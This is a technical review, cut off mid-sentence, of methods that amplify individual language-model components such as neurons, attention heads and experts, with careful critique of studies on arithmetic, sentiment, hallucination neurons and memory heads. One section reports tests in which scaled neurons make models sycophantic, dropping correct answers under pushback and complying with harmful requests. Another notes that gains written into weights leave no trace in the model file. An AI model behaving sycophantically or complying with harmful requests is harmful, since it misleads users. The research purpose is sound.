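# Amplifying individual components of a language model without retraining: methods, reliability and side effects

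## The parts of a language model and the ways to amplify them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training sets the model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Researchers can also change a trained model's behaviour while it runs by amplifying one of its internal parts, which means increasing that part's effect on the output. Amplification requires access to the model's internals, so most published work uses small and mid-sized open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

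A component is any part of the model whose output can be changed separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, an expert, a layer or a sparse autoencoder feature. The gain is the multiplier on that output. A gain of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a gain of 0 removes the component.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer's computation as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector for each token, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Each layer has two blocks, one for attention and one feed-forward, and both work by addition:

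x after attention = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x after the layer = x after attention + (feed-forward output)

According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which components affect one another across layers and positions. A change to one head in layer 5 therefore affects layer 20 by altering the sum that layer 20 takes as input.

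An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares the current token with itself and all earlier ones, gives each a weight (the weights sum to 1), and adds up vectors computed from those positions in proportion to the weights. The head's query and key matrices determine the weights, while its value and output matrices determine what information it moves to the current position. Multiplying the head's output by a gain changes the size of its contribution without changing its own attention weights.

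The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each with a vector of input weights w and a vector of output weights u. The neuron's activation is a single number, n = φ(x · w), where x is the block's input at that position and φ is a simple non-linear function. The block then adds n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues liken w to a pattern detector and u to the content added when the pattern matches. Many newer models compute n with an extra multiplication, called a gate, but the output is still a sum of this form.

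Before each block, the model normalises the block's input vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their spread and multiplying each entry by a learned factor. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction. Because of this rescaling, enlarging one component's output shrinks the share of all the others.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

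p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If the last normalisation is held fixed, each logit is a sum with one term for every head and every feed-forward block, because the final state is a sum and the unembedding matrix is linear. Doubling a head's output doubles its own term. It also changes the terms of later components that read from the altered residual stream, and those changes may not be proportional to the change in the head's output.

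### Experts and learned features

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in some or all layers with many parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a small function called the router scores every expert based on the token's current vector, runs only the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs using weights derived from those scores. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Unlike an ordinary transformer, it also allows one to change which experts run without changing what any expert computes.

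Neurons make awkward units for anyone looking for concepts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to get around this. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

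Each direction d with its coefficient f is a feature. A feature is active on few inputs, and these often have something recognisable in common, such as a place, a programming error or a tone of voice. Features are an imperfect description of the model's activations, fitted after training, so a feature is a component in a looser sense than an attention head is.

### Four operations

Let c be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at one token. Multiplying it by a gain g gives

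x′ = x + g · c

*H-Neurons* (2025) applies this operation to single neurons and shows that a neuron's contribution to its layer's output is exactly proportional to the gain, while the contributions of the layer's other neurons don't change. A negative gain reverses the sign of the component's contribution.

Clamping fixes an activation at a chosen value k whatever the input:

n′ = k

Here n is a neuron's activation. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the same operation is x′ = x + (k − f) · d, which replaces the feature's current coefficient f with k and leaves the rest of x unchanged. A gain and a clamp differ most when the component is inactive. A neuron at 0 stays at 0 under any gain, but a clamp switches it on at every token, including tokens unrelated to it.

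With experts, the usual intervention is a bias b on the router's score r for one expert:

r′ = r + b

A positive b makes the model select the expert for more tokens. It also raises the expert's share of the mixture if the model computes its mixing weights from the biased scores rather than the original ones.

The last operation runs a layer again. Write the layer as L(x) = x + U(x), where U is the update that the layer adds. Then

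x′ = L(L(x)) = x + U(x) + U(x + U(x))

Running a layer twice resembles applying a gain of 2 to its update, but the two updates generally differ because the second pass takes as input a residual stream that the first has changed. Repeating the layer adds computing time but no new weights.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors

Prompting works through any chat window and changes only the input, so every component still computes the function it learned in training. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and replaces the weights W with W + ΔW. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices.

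A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, with α as the strength. One usual recipe for v takes the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on prompts that do not. People often speak of steering and amplification as one thing. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, set them side by side:

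adding a vector: h′ = h + αv

scaling: h′ = h · (1 + αs)

where s is a single number and 1 + αs is the gain. Adding v can turn the activation in a new direction. Scaling can only lengthen, shorten or reverse the vector already there. It also takes far fewer numbers to specify: for a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, one intervention per layer and position comes to 1,459,200 parameters with vectors and 912 with scalars.

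Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put most of these methods into one formula for a linear layer with weights W and bias b:

output = (W + m₁ΔW) · input + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes W, and a steering vector changes only b. Amplifying a component by a constant gain g also changes W. Here ΔW is the component's own slice of W multiplied by g − 1, so the change only rescales what the weights already contain.

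For small changes, steering and fine-tuning are nearly equivalent. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) computes steering vectors directly from fine-tuned weight changes, with a bound on the approximation error that grows with the square of the strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar match to first order, but also describes a difference in blocks that output x + F(x), where x is the input and F(x) is what the feed-forward part adds. Fine-tuning the output weights changes only F(x), whereas steering after the block acts on the whole sum. The steering in that paper is a trained function of the activation, which is more flexible than a fixed vector. Applying a gain g to the feed-forward output gives x + g · F(x), so by this test amplification is more like a very restricted kind of fine-tuning, with one number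 to set, than like steering.

### Writing a gain into the weights

Researchers usually apply a gain through a hook, a function that the software calls partway through the computation. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) use this method on two versions of GPT-2, a small early model, in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, and note that removing the hook returns the model exactly to its original state. This is because the hook leaves the model file unchanged, but a gain can also be written into the file itself.

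Take an attention head that produces a vector H, which the model then multiplies by the head's slice W of the output matrix. Scaling the vector and scaling the matrix give the same result:

(g · H) W = H (g · W)

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) uses a separate gain for each entry of H. These gains form a diagonal matrix that can be multiplied permanently into W. For a neuron, it is enough to rescale the output weights, since (g · n)u = n(g · u). *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) folds its gains on attention heads into either the value weights or the output weights. It uses the output weights in models where several heads share one set of value weights, because each head still has its own slice of the output weights. Folding the gains into the weights does not change the model's speed.

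A gain can be folded into the weights this way only if it is the same at every token and on every prompt. A gain that applies to arithmetic questions but not to poetry has to be applied by code while the model runs. A neuron clamped at every token contributes the constant vector k · u, so one can set its output weights to zero and add that constant to a bias.

A steering vector adds a constant offset, which has to be stored in a bias because no matrix can add the same vector to every output regardless of the input. The claim in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) that weights cannot absorb a constant offset is therefore compatible with Xu and colleagues' description of the same offset as a change to the bias. Some recent model families, including Llama and OLMo, leave biases out of their attention matrices, so adding the offset there requires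 a new parameter and software that reads it.

"Without retraining" therefore describes only how a change was made, and the model file may still differ afterwards. Folding a gain into the weights leaves the file's size and layout the same and nothing in it marks the edit, so a recipient would have to compare it with the original. Anyone who recorded the gain can undo the edit by dividing by it, unless the gain was 0. Further training does not reliably undo the edit. Glass and colleagues wrote an amplified direction for brief answers into the weights of five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Across all their experiments, later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any weight edit, even though longer answers mostly or wholly returned in two of the five models under one form of training.

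"Without retraining" is also a loose description of the method used by Lee and colleagues. They freeze every original weight but learn their gains by gradient descent on 50 generated examples per task, which is training in any ordinary sense, though of very few numbers.

### The idea of an under-used ability

The usual explanation for why amplifying an existing component can help is that a model may have an ability but fail to use it. Akhtar and colleagues attribute some of GPT-2's arithmetic errors to circuits that respond too weakly during normal use. Lee and colleagues argue that well-trained models can find a fact in a text of any length, but that biases from training interfere as the text grows. In one wrong answer from LongChat-7B, they found a visible peak in the logits for the correct digit, but it was lower than the peak for the digit the model output. *Failure by Interference* (2025)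 traces mistakes with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, the wrong one with a logit of 5.0 and the right one with a logit of 4.6, and one head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and nothing to the wrong one's. The right token has a probability of about 40%. Ignoring indirect effects, a gain of 2 on that head raises the right token's logit to 5.1 and its probability to about 52%, making it the more likely token without any retraining. If the head had contributed 0 to both logits, no gain would have changed the probabilities.

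Scaling cannot amplify a component whose activation is zero. Akhtar and colleagues accept that scaling cannot recover a representation that does not exist. Glass and colleagues make the same point about directions, since amplification multiplies only the part of the activation that already lies along the direction and so cannot create a missing feature. Clamps and steering vectors can add activation on a token where the component was inactive, but the later layers must still contain weights that turn this change into something useful.

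A low probability on the right answer could mean that the model underuses an ability or that it lacks the ability, and nobody can tell which from the outside. An improvement after amplification does not settle the question, since amplification might simply make digits more likely everywhere and so raise the score on a test whose answers are digits. The possibility of an underused ability is a reasonable motive for trying an intervention, but each case needs its own tests.

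### The order of the work

1. Find the component. One can compare activity on inputs that call for the behaviour with activity on inputs that do not, or switch components off one at a time and see what breaks.
2. Apply the change. This means choosing an operation and the layers and token positions where it acts.
3. Set the strength, using data reserved for that purpose. Too little has no effect and too much wrecks the text.
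4. Test the effect with a held-out test, on data that played no part in choosing the component or the strength. A random-component control belongs here as well: the same intervention on components picked at random, to show that the choice mattered.
5. Test everything else. Any change in a behaviour or ability other than the intended one is a side effect, and since all components share the residual stream, side effects can turn up in tasks that look unrelated.
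6. Decide whether to use it, against a capability budget, the largest loss on protected benchmarks that one will accept. The budget is worth little unless someone fixes it before seeing the results. An intervention that goes into use without steps 4 and 5 is an unverified intervention, however good it looked while its maker was tuning it.

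## Amplifying neurons

Even GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward neurons each, about 98,000 in all, so amplifying a handful of them first requires a way to choose which ones. Researchers mostly do this by comparing average activations or fitting a probe. Both methods select neurons by when they are active, not by how they affect the output.

### Choosing the neurons

The simpler method compares averages. One runs the model on text that calls for the behaviour and on neutral text, records every neuron's activation n, and computes for neuron j

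dⱼ = (mean of nⱼ on task text) − (mean of nⱼ on neutral text)

The neurons with the largest positive d are the candidates. Akhtar and colleagues compare arithmetic questions with plain descriptive sentences. The method needs little data and no fitting, but d reflects every difference between the two sets of text. Arithmetic questions contain digits and descriptive sentences mostly don't, so a neuron that responds to any digit will have a large positive d even if it plays no part in addition.

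The choice of neutral text therefore matters a lot. The same team looked for neurons tied to positive reviews and neurons tied to negative ones. When they compared each kind of review with neutral text, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 53%. Comparing positive reviews directly with negative ones gave two sets of 10 neurons with none in common. Languages offer a cleaner contrast because the same content can appear in each. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues amplified neurons that correlate strongly with a single language, for 18 languages in three models.

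The other method fits a sparse linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no behaviour the usual choice is logistic regression:

P(behaviour) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xⱼ measures the activity of neuron j and θⱼ is its weight. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and a few thousand examples, a great many weightings fit the data perfectly. Adding a penalty on the weights narrows the choice, so the fit minimises

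−(log-likelihood of the labels) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

This absolute-value penalty, known as L1, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are selected, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them.

When neurons duplicate one another, an L1 penalty can choose between them arbitrarily. Suppose two neurons always have the same x. A weight of 2 on one and 0 on the other gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on each, and the L1 penalty is 2λ either way, so small accidents of sampling or fitting determine which neuron keeps a nonzero weight. A penalty on squared weights (L2) would be 4λ for the uneven split and 2λ for the even one, so it spreads the weight across both neurons.

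### Selective Neuron Amplification

Akhtar and colleagues chose their neurons by comparing averages and call the whole procedure Selective Neuron Amplification. They tested it on 12 tasks, made up of arithmetic, poetry, code completion and logic at three levels of difficulty each. For every task they tried all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons, and 12 gains from 1.1 to 2.4. That makes 2,016 settings per task and 24,192 in total. The score is the probability p that the model gives to the correct next token, and they express improvement relative to where the model started:

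improvement = (p after − p before) / p before × 100%

Their central claim is that the starting probability, which they call baseline confidence, predicts the benefit of amplification better than the type of task does. The Spearman correlation between baseline confidence and benefit, which compares only rankings, is −0.762 (p = 0.004), with a 95% interval from −0.918 to −0.351. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is −0.503 (p = 0.095), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

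From this they build a model with three zones. Zone 1 covers tasks with a baseline below 0.07, which include all the arithmetic and the medium and hard poetry. These improved by 27.85% on average and by 70.3% at best. Zone 3 covers tasks with a baseline above 0.10, which include all the code, all the logic and the easy poetry. These rarely improved by more than 7%. They expect Zone 2, between 0.07 and 0.10, to be unstable, but no task fell in that range, so this part of the model is a guess.

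The evidence for ranking baseline above task type is weaker than the large number of runs makes it look. The correlation has only 12 data points, one per task, and the tasks come in four families. Every arithmetic task has a low baseline and every code and logic task has a high one, so those nine tasks can't be used to separate the effect of baseline from the effect of task type. Only poetry includes both low and high baselines. The easy version starts at 0.152 and the medium version at 0.066. Akhtar and colleagues describe the difference in response between them as noticeable, though medium poetry gained little by the standards of Zone 1.

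The paper also attributes about 58% of the variation to baseline, 28% to how localised the relevant neurons are and 14% to task type. The 58% is the square of the Spearman correlation, and the other two figures are rough estimates. The three add up to exactly 100%, so none of the variation is attributed to chance, even though the sample is only 12.

### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

A relative measure favours low baselines even if amplification does the same thing everywhere. To see this, suppose an intervention raises the correct token's logit by δ and leaves every other logit alone. The softmax then gives

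p after = p·eᵟ / (1 − p + p·eᵟ)

The following figures are an illustration with δ = 0.25 and come from no experiment.

| Baseline probability | Probability afterwards | Relative improvement | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0038 | 28% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 12% | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.920 | 2% | 2.0 |

The push is the same in all three rows, but relative improvement falls as the baseline rises. A token with a baseline probability of 0.9 can't improve by more than about 11%, because its probability can't exceed 1. We should therefore expect a negative rank correlation between baseline and relative improvement even from a method that uses no information about under-used circuits. The middle row gains the most in percentage points, so the ranking of the tasks depends on whether improvement is measured in relative terms or in percentage points.

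This doesn't explain the whole result, though. The code tasks had baselines between 0.32 and 0.51, where a push of 0.25 would improve the probability by about 12% to 18%, but Akhtar and colleagues found 3.2%. By the same formula, the average gain in Zone 1 corresponds to a push of roughly 0.25, and the average gain on code to a push of 0.05 to 0.07. If the two averages are comparable, amplification pushed the correct token less on code. The change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), would be a cleaner measure because it equals δ whatever the baseline. Recomputing the 12 improvements that way would separate the part of the pattern due to the metric from the part due to the model.

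A 70% improvement may also make little difference to a user. If the correct token's baseline probability is below 0.07, the improvement leaves it below 0.12. The arithmetic baselines ran from 0.003 to 0.026, so even the best relative gain would leave the right answer below 0.05. The paper's most striking figure, a mean improvement of 179% on arithmetic in Pythia-160M (another small open model), starts from baselines of 0.0002 to 0.0032. Nearly tripling 0.0032 gives about 0.009, so a model that picks its most likely token would probably still output the same wrong answer.

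### The missing control, and what happened to poetry

The paper reports no random-neuron control, so scaling any 15 neurons in the same layer might have a similar effect. Akhtar and colleagues do find that the best layer depends on the type of task but not on its difficulty. It is layer 8 for arithmetic, 10 for logic, 21 for poetry and 22 for code. This is some evidence that the choice of layer matters, but it doesn't show that the choice of neurons within a layer does. In Pythia-160M, which has half as many layers, the best layer for arithmetic was layer 0, so the best layer doesn't carry over to the smaller model in any obvious way.

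Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons in GPT-2 that adjust how confident the output is without changing the order of the tokens. If amplification flattened the output distribution, unlikely tokens would gain probability and the leading ones would lose it, so a correct answer starting at 0.003 could rise along with thousands of wrong ones. A control that checks whether the wrong numbers rose by as much as the right number would test this directly.

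The paper's most useful result may be the one on interference. Amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons at layer 8 with a gain of 2.5 cut poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying the poetry neurons at layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues suggest this is because a change at layer 8 reaches every later layer, whereas the arithmetic is already done by layer 21.

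That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. If arithmetic performance means the probability of the correct token, it started at 0.026 at most and could not have fallen by 8 points. The paper doesn't list fluency among its four metrics, which makes the size of the drop hard to judge. It also describes the layer 8 intervention as having almost no effect on poetry or code, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 8 to 12 points unless the two statements concern different measures. Still, a loss on an unrelated task is a warning sign that any replication should investigate.

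### The sentiment test

Akhtar and colleagues then moved to a standard classification task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They took 200 examples from a dataset called SST-2 and compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Medium gave to the words "positive" and "negative". Every example fell below the old threshold of 0.07, since the model spreads probability over some 50,000 tokens, so they defined confidence afresh as a margin:

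margin = |P(positive) − P(negative)| / (P(positive) + P(negative))

Amplifying sentiment neurons at layer 21 raised accuracy from 34.8% to 93.9% in the low-confidence group (margins below 0.30). This improvement required a gain of about 12, far above the range that worked on the other tasks. Accuracy in the high-confidence group (margins above 0.60) didn't change at any of 60 settings.

For each review, the team amplified the neurons tied to that review's true label, so the person running the intervention has to know the answer already. The rise to 93.9% therefore shows that a large enough gain can push the output in a chosen direction, but it can't show that the model had an ability it was failing to use.

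The contrast between the two groups follows from how they were defined. A margin of 0.30 means odds of 65 to 35, or a logit gap of 0.62. A margin of 0.60 means odds of 80 to 20, or a logit gap of 1.39. Any push towards the true label between 0.62 and 1.39 will correct every mistake in the low-confidence group and none in the high-confidence group. Akhtar and colleagues take the unchanged group as proof that its circuits are saturated, but a push of the same size on every example would produce the same result.

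The starting accuracy of 34.8% (23 of 66) is also odd. Random guessing would average 50% and would get 23 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. Two other samples gave 31.8% and 34.4%. A model that reliably does worse than guessing has some information but uses it badly, most likely here because it is biased towards one label.

As a hypothetical example, suppose GPT-2 has a bias of 1 logit towards "positive" on every review, and the review itself adds 0.8 if it is positive and subtracts 0.8 if it is negative. Positive reviews then score +1.8 and negative reviews score +0.2, so the model labels both as positive but is less confident about the negative ones. The low-confidence group therefore fills with misclassified negative reviews. Subtracting 1 from every score would fix nearly all of them, without finding any neurons or knowing the true labels. The bias could also be towards "negative".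 Counting the true labels in the low-confidence group would show whether such a bias was present. Amplification should be expected to beat the baseline of applying the same constant correction to every review.

### Hallucination neurons

Neurons associated with hallucination (fluent but false answers) have received closer scrutiny because two other teams have tried to reproduce the original claim. The original paper, *H-Neurons*, used a sparse probe. The team asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. This filter removes lucky guesses and one-off slips. A separate model then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

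For each neuron the team measured its share of what the feed-forward block writes:

contribution of neuron j = ‖nⱼuⱼ‖ / ‖n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + …‖

where uⱼ is the neuron's vector of output weights and the double bars denote length. This improves on raw activation, since a very active neuron with tiny output weights barely affects anything. But the measure uses only lengths. It reflects how much a neuron writes, and a neuron that pushes towards the right answer can score as high as one that pushes towards the wrong answer.

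The probe was trained to distinguish the answer words of false responses from the answer words of true responses and from all other words. The team called the neurons with positive weights hallucination neurons. These made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand neurons across six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The team set λ by combining the probe's accuracy on held-out data with the model's trivia performance when the chosen neurons were suppressed, so the selection of neurons already depended partly on the result of an intervention.

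These neurons work well as detectors. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe distinguished false trivia answers from true ones 83.6% of the time, against 65.2% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, which the probe wasn't trained on, it scored 72.0% against 61.8%. The neurons did worse than random ones in one case, Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where they scored 43.1% against 50.6%. Random neurons often do better than guessing, which suggests that signs of a coming mistake are spread widely through the network.

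The team then multiplied the neurons' activations by gains from 0 to 3 and ran four tests:

- whether the model answers a question built on a false premise instead of correcting it
- whether it adopts false information supplied in the prompt
- whether it drops a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right"
- whether it goes along with harmful requests

All four rates generally rose with the gain. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of gain, the rates rose by an average of roughly 9 and 7 points over the full range. In Gemma-3-4B, however, how often the model gave in to the user increased and then decreased. The team concluded that the neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy requests even when doing so compromises truth or safety, and that hallucination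 is one form of it.

That evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, for two reasons. First, *H-Neurons* compares its detection results with a random-neuron baseline but describes no such baseline for the scaling tests. A slightly damaged model might also miss false premises and abandon correct answers, so some of the rise could come from disturbing the network in general rather than from scaling these particular neurons. Second, none of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions, which is the behaviour used to select the neurons. The test with false information in the prompt is especially hard to interpret because the prompt asks the model to answer from the text provided, so a higher score could reflect better reading.

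### Two follow-ups

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, fitted probes to detect false answers in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. Within one area, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.783. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly picked wrong answer than to a randomly picked right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The figure fell to 0.563 when the probes were used in a different area. Some did far worse than guessing, as in one 4-billion-parameter model where the neurons that predicted mistakes on code tended to predict correct answers on moral questions (AUROC 0.210).

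Vaddi and Vaddi tested scaling on three of the models, using 200 held-out questions per area, gains of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, and random neurons as a control. Scaling the neurons barely changed the rate of wrong answers. Removing them (a gain of 0) raised it by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), about 7 answers in 3,600 if every question counts equally, and a gain of 3 lowered it by 0.0006. Random neurons also had an effect close to zero. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination and that such a small group is not enough to control it.

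Their procedure differed from the original in two ways. They labelled each question from the model's generated answer, whereas the original required ten consistent answers, and they multiplied activation by the length of the output weights without dividing by the block's total output. Either change could have led them to select somewhat different neurons.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested both detection and scaling on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical relative MedGemma. Detection held up again. In Gemma 3, just eight neurons gave an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, and nine gave 0.811 on trivia. However, four neurons gave only 0.628 on questions people typed into a search engine.

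They also report that the neurons as a group have a causal effect. Removing the nine trivia neurons from Gemma 3 lowered its accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472 (p < 0.001), whereas accuracy should have risen if the neurons were causing false answers. Removing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482, which is more than half of that drop. Doubling the trivia neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490.

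In MedGemma, removing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477 (p = 0.026), while removing random neurons raised it to 0.504, a larger change. The p-values compare the altered model with the unaltered one, not chosen neurons with random ones. Cavus and colleagues read these results as confirming control by the chosen neurons as a group. The figures support a small effect in Gemma 3, but the effect in MedGemma is unclear. The team did not test general ability, and they acknowledge that ordinary damage to the model could account for the drop.

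Their strongest finding is that the probe's choice of neurons varies with the data and the penalty. Of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma 3 across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it left out. Refitting on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately, with pairs of sets sharing 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked at the top. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

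We would expect this if L1 were choosing among near-duplicate neurons. A probe trained on the search-engine questions still reached 0.809 on the biomedical ones, although the two selections had no neuron in common. Many different sets of neurons carry a signal that a probe can use.

### Predicting a behaviour without controlling it

A neuron's probe weight θⱼ depends on when the neuron is active, while its effect on the model's output depends on its output weights uⱼ and on how later layers use what it adds. For example, a neuron that responds to obscure names will predict hallucination well, because questions about obscure people produce more false answers. But doubling the neuron's output won't necessarily make the model invent anything, and removing the neuron won't supply the missing fact.

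Duplicate neurons may also help explain the null result. If ten neurons push the model equally towards guessing, the probe may keep only one because one is enough to read the signal. Removing that neuron leaves the other nine still pushing, and doubling it increases the total push by only a tenth. This explanation is uncertain because neurons with correlated activity don't necessarily have similar output weights. Scaling the whole correlated cluster at once could test it. Cavus and colleagues propose a related check for future work, a control group drawn from neurons that correlate highly with the chosen ones.

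The three sets of results may also conflict less than they seem, because each team measured something different. *H-Neurons* counted how often the model went along with a misleading, doubtful or harmful prompt. Vaddi and Vaddi counted wrong answers, and in five of their six areas the model chose from a fixed set of options. If the neurons affect whether a model answers or says it doesn't know, a multiple-choice test will mostly fail to detect that effect. Cavus and colleagues let the model answer freely, but they scored refusals as incorrect.

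That rule could even explain why accuracy fell. Suppose a model gives 248 right answers and 252 false ones to 500 questions (counts made up to match the reported accuracies), and removing the neurons makes it more willing to decline. If 12 right answers that had been lucky guesses and 40 false ones become "I don't know", accuracy falls from 0.496 to 0.472, exactly the drop in Gemma 3, while false answers fall from 252 to 212. On this reading, the neurons do influence willingness to answer, as originally proposed, but accuracy is the wrong measure of that influence.

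Nobody has shown that this happened. The teams also used different models, labels and numbers of neurons. The original selection in Gemma-3-4B had about 35 neurons, while the later trivia test used nine, and a larger group might have more influence. The original scaling effect could also turn out to be smaller when compared with the effect of scaling random neurons. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test one set of neurons in one model on both the four compliance tests and ordinary questions, count right, false and declined answers separately, and repeat the same runs with random neurons.

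## Scaling attention heads

Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, has 384 attention heads, whereas GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 feed-forward neurons. Because there are so few heads, researchers can measure each one's effect on the output instead of judging it by when it is active.

At each token, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

c = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) W

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the attention weights on the current and earlier tokens, the v's are the value vectors at those tokens, and W is the head's slice of the output matrix. Multiplying every v by a gain g multiplies c by g, so scaling a head's value vectors is the same as scaling its output, and neither changes the attention weights.

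### Attention reweighting

Another family of methods changes the attention weights so that heads draw more on tokens the user has marked as important. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older method of this kind, PASTA, which multiplies the weights on marked tokens by a factor above 1. PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which fast routines such as FlashAttention avoid storing. On Qwen3-8B, with inputs averaging 4,362 tokens, it raised the time per input from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and the memory for a batch of ten from 28 to 51 GB. The paper's own method, SEKA, adds only 0.03 seconds because it edits the marked tokens' key vectors before the model computes any attention weights. Both methods require choosing which heads to steer. PASTA often relies on a computationally intensive search for each task, while SEKA keeps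 the heads whose key vectors change most when the question in the prompt becomes relevant to the marked text. This filter raised scores in one test and lowered them in another. When the team replaced SEKA's learned directions with random ones, Qwen3-4B scored 88.7 on a pronoun-rewriting task with the filter and 37.0 without it. On a factual task with Qwen3-14B, the filtered version scored 86.3 and the unfiltered one 95.3.

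### Direct attribution

Direct attribution measures how much a head's output adds to the logit of one answer compared with another. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the vector c that the head adds at the last token.
2. Take the two rows of the unembedding matrix, u₁ and u₂, that belong to the competing answers.
3. Compute c · u₁ − c · u₂. A positive result means that the head favours the first answer.
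4. Repeat this for every head over many prompts, and keep the heads that consistently favour one side.

The method takes little compute because one run per prompt covers all the heads. But it measures only c's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later layers, including any compensation by other heads.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used this method to study how a model responds when a prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. Each prompt stated a false capital ("The capital of Poland is London") and then asked for that country's capital. The paper calls a head that favours the learned answer (Warsaw) a memory head, and one that favours the prompt's answer (London) an in-context head.

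The team computed the scores on 200 prompts to shortlist heads. The model had answered half of these prompts from memory and half from the prompt itself. The team then tried a range of gains on the same 200 prompts, kept one memory head and one in-context head, each with its best gain, and applied these settings to all 62,992 combinations of country and capital.

Before any change, Pythia-1.4B gave the prompt's answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43% of the time. Scaling the memory head by a negative gain, so that it pushes against the memorised answer, changed these figures to 86.2% and 4%. The paper gives this gain as −0.7 in one place and −1.5 in another.

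Reversing the head also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number of answers beginning with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the 57,440 gave the city from the prompt. These roughly 52,800 answers cover 84% of all the prompts, so nearly all of the 86.2% of answers that gave the prompt's city repeated the prompt's first sentence. Many of the earlier failures had only repeated the country's name, and about a third of the net gain came from a fall in answers that named neither city. The reversal may therefore have made the model more likely to copy a sentence, which is a simpler change than making it trust the prompt over its memory.

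All 62,992 prompts share one template and include the 200 used for tuning, so the test is narrower than its size suggests. When Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and gains to CounterFact, a set of facts from many domains, both kinds of answer became less common and invalid answers became more common. The memory head's weights mostly promote place-related words, which may explain why it didn't help with products or dates. They reported no random-head control and no test of general ability, although they saw no substantial change in the quality of the text.

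### Three heads for persona

Direct attribution needs an output token to measure against, and no single token marks a trait such as humour. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, instead measure each head against a direction inside the model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with system prompts that induce a trait and with others that suppress it. Before and after every attention and feed-forward block, they computed the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. In the residual stream, the resulting direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed almost constant.

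Within that layer, each head's score is the dot product

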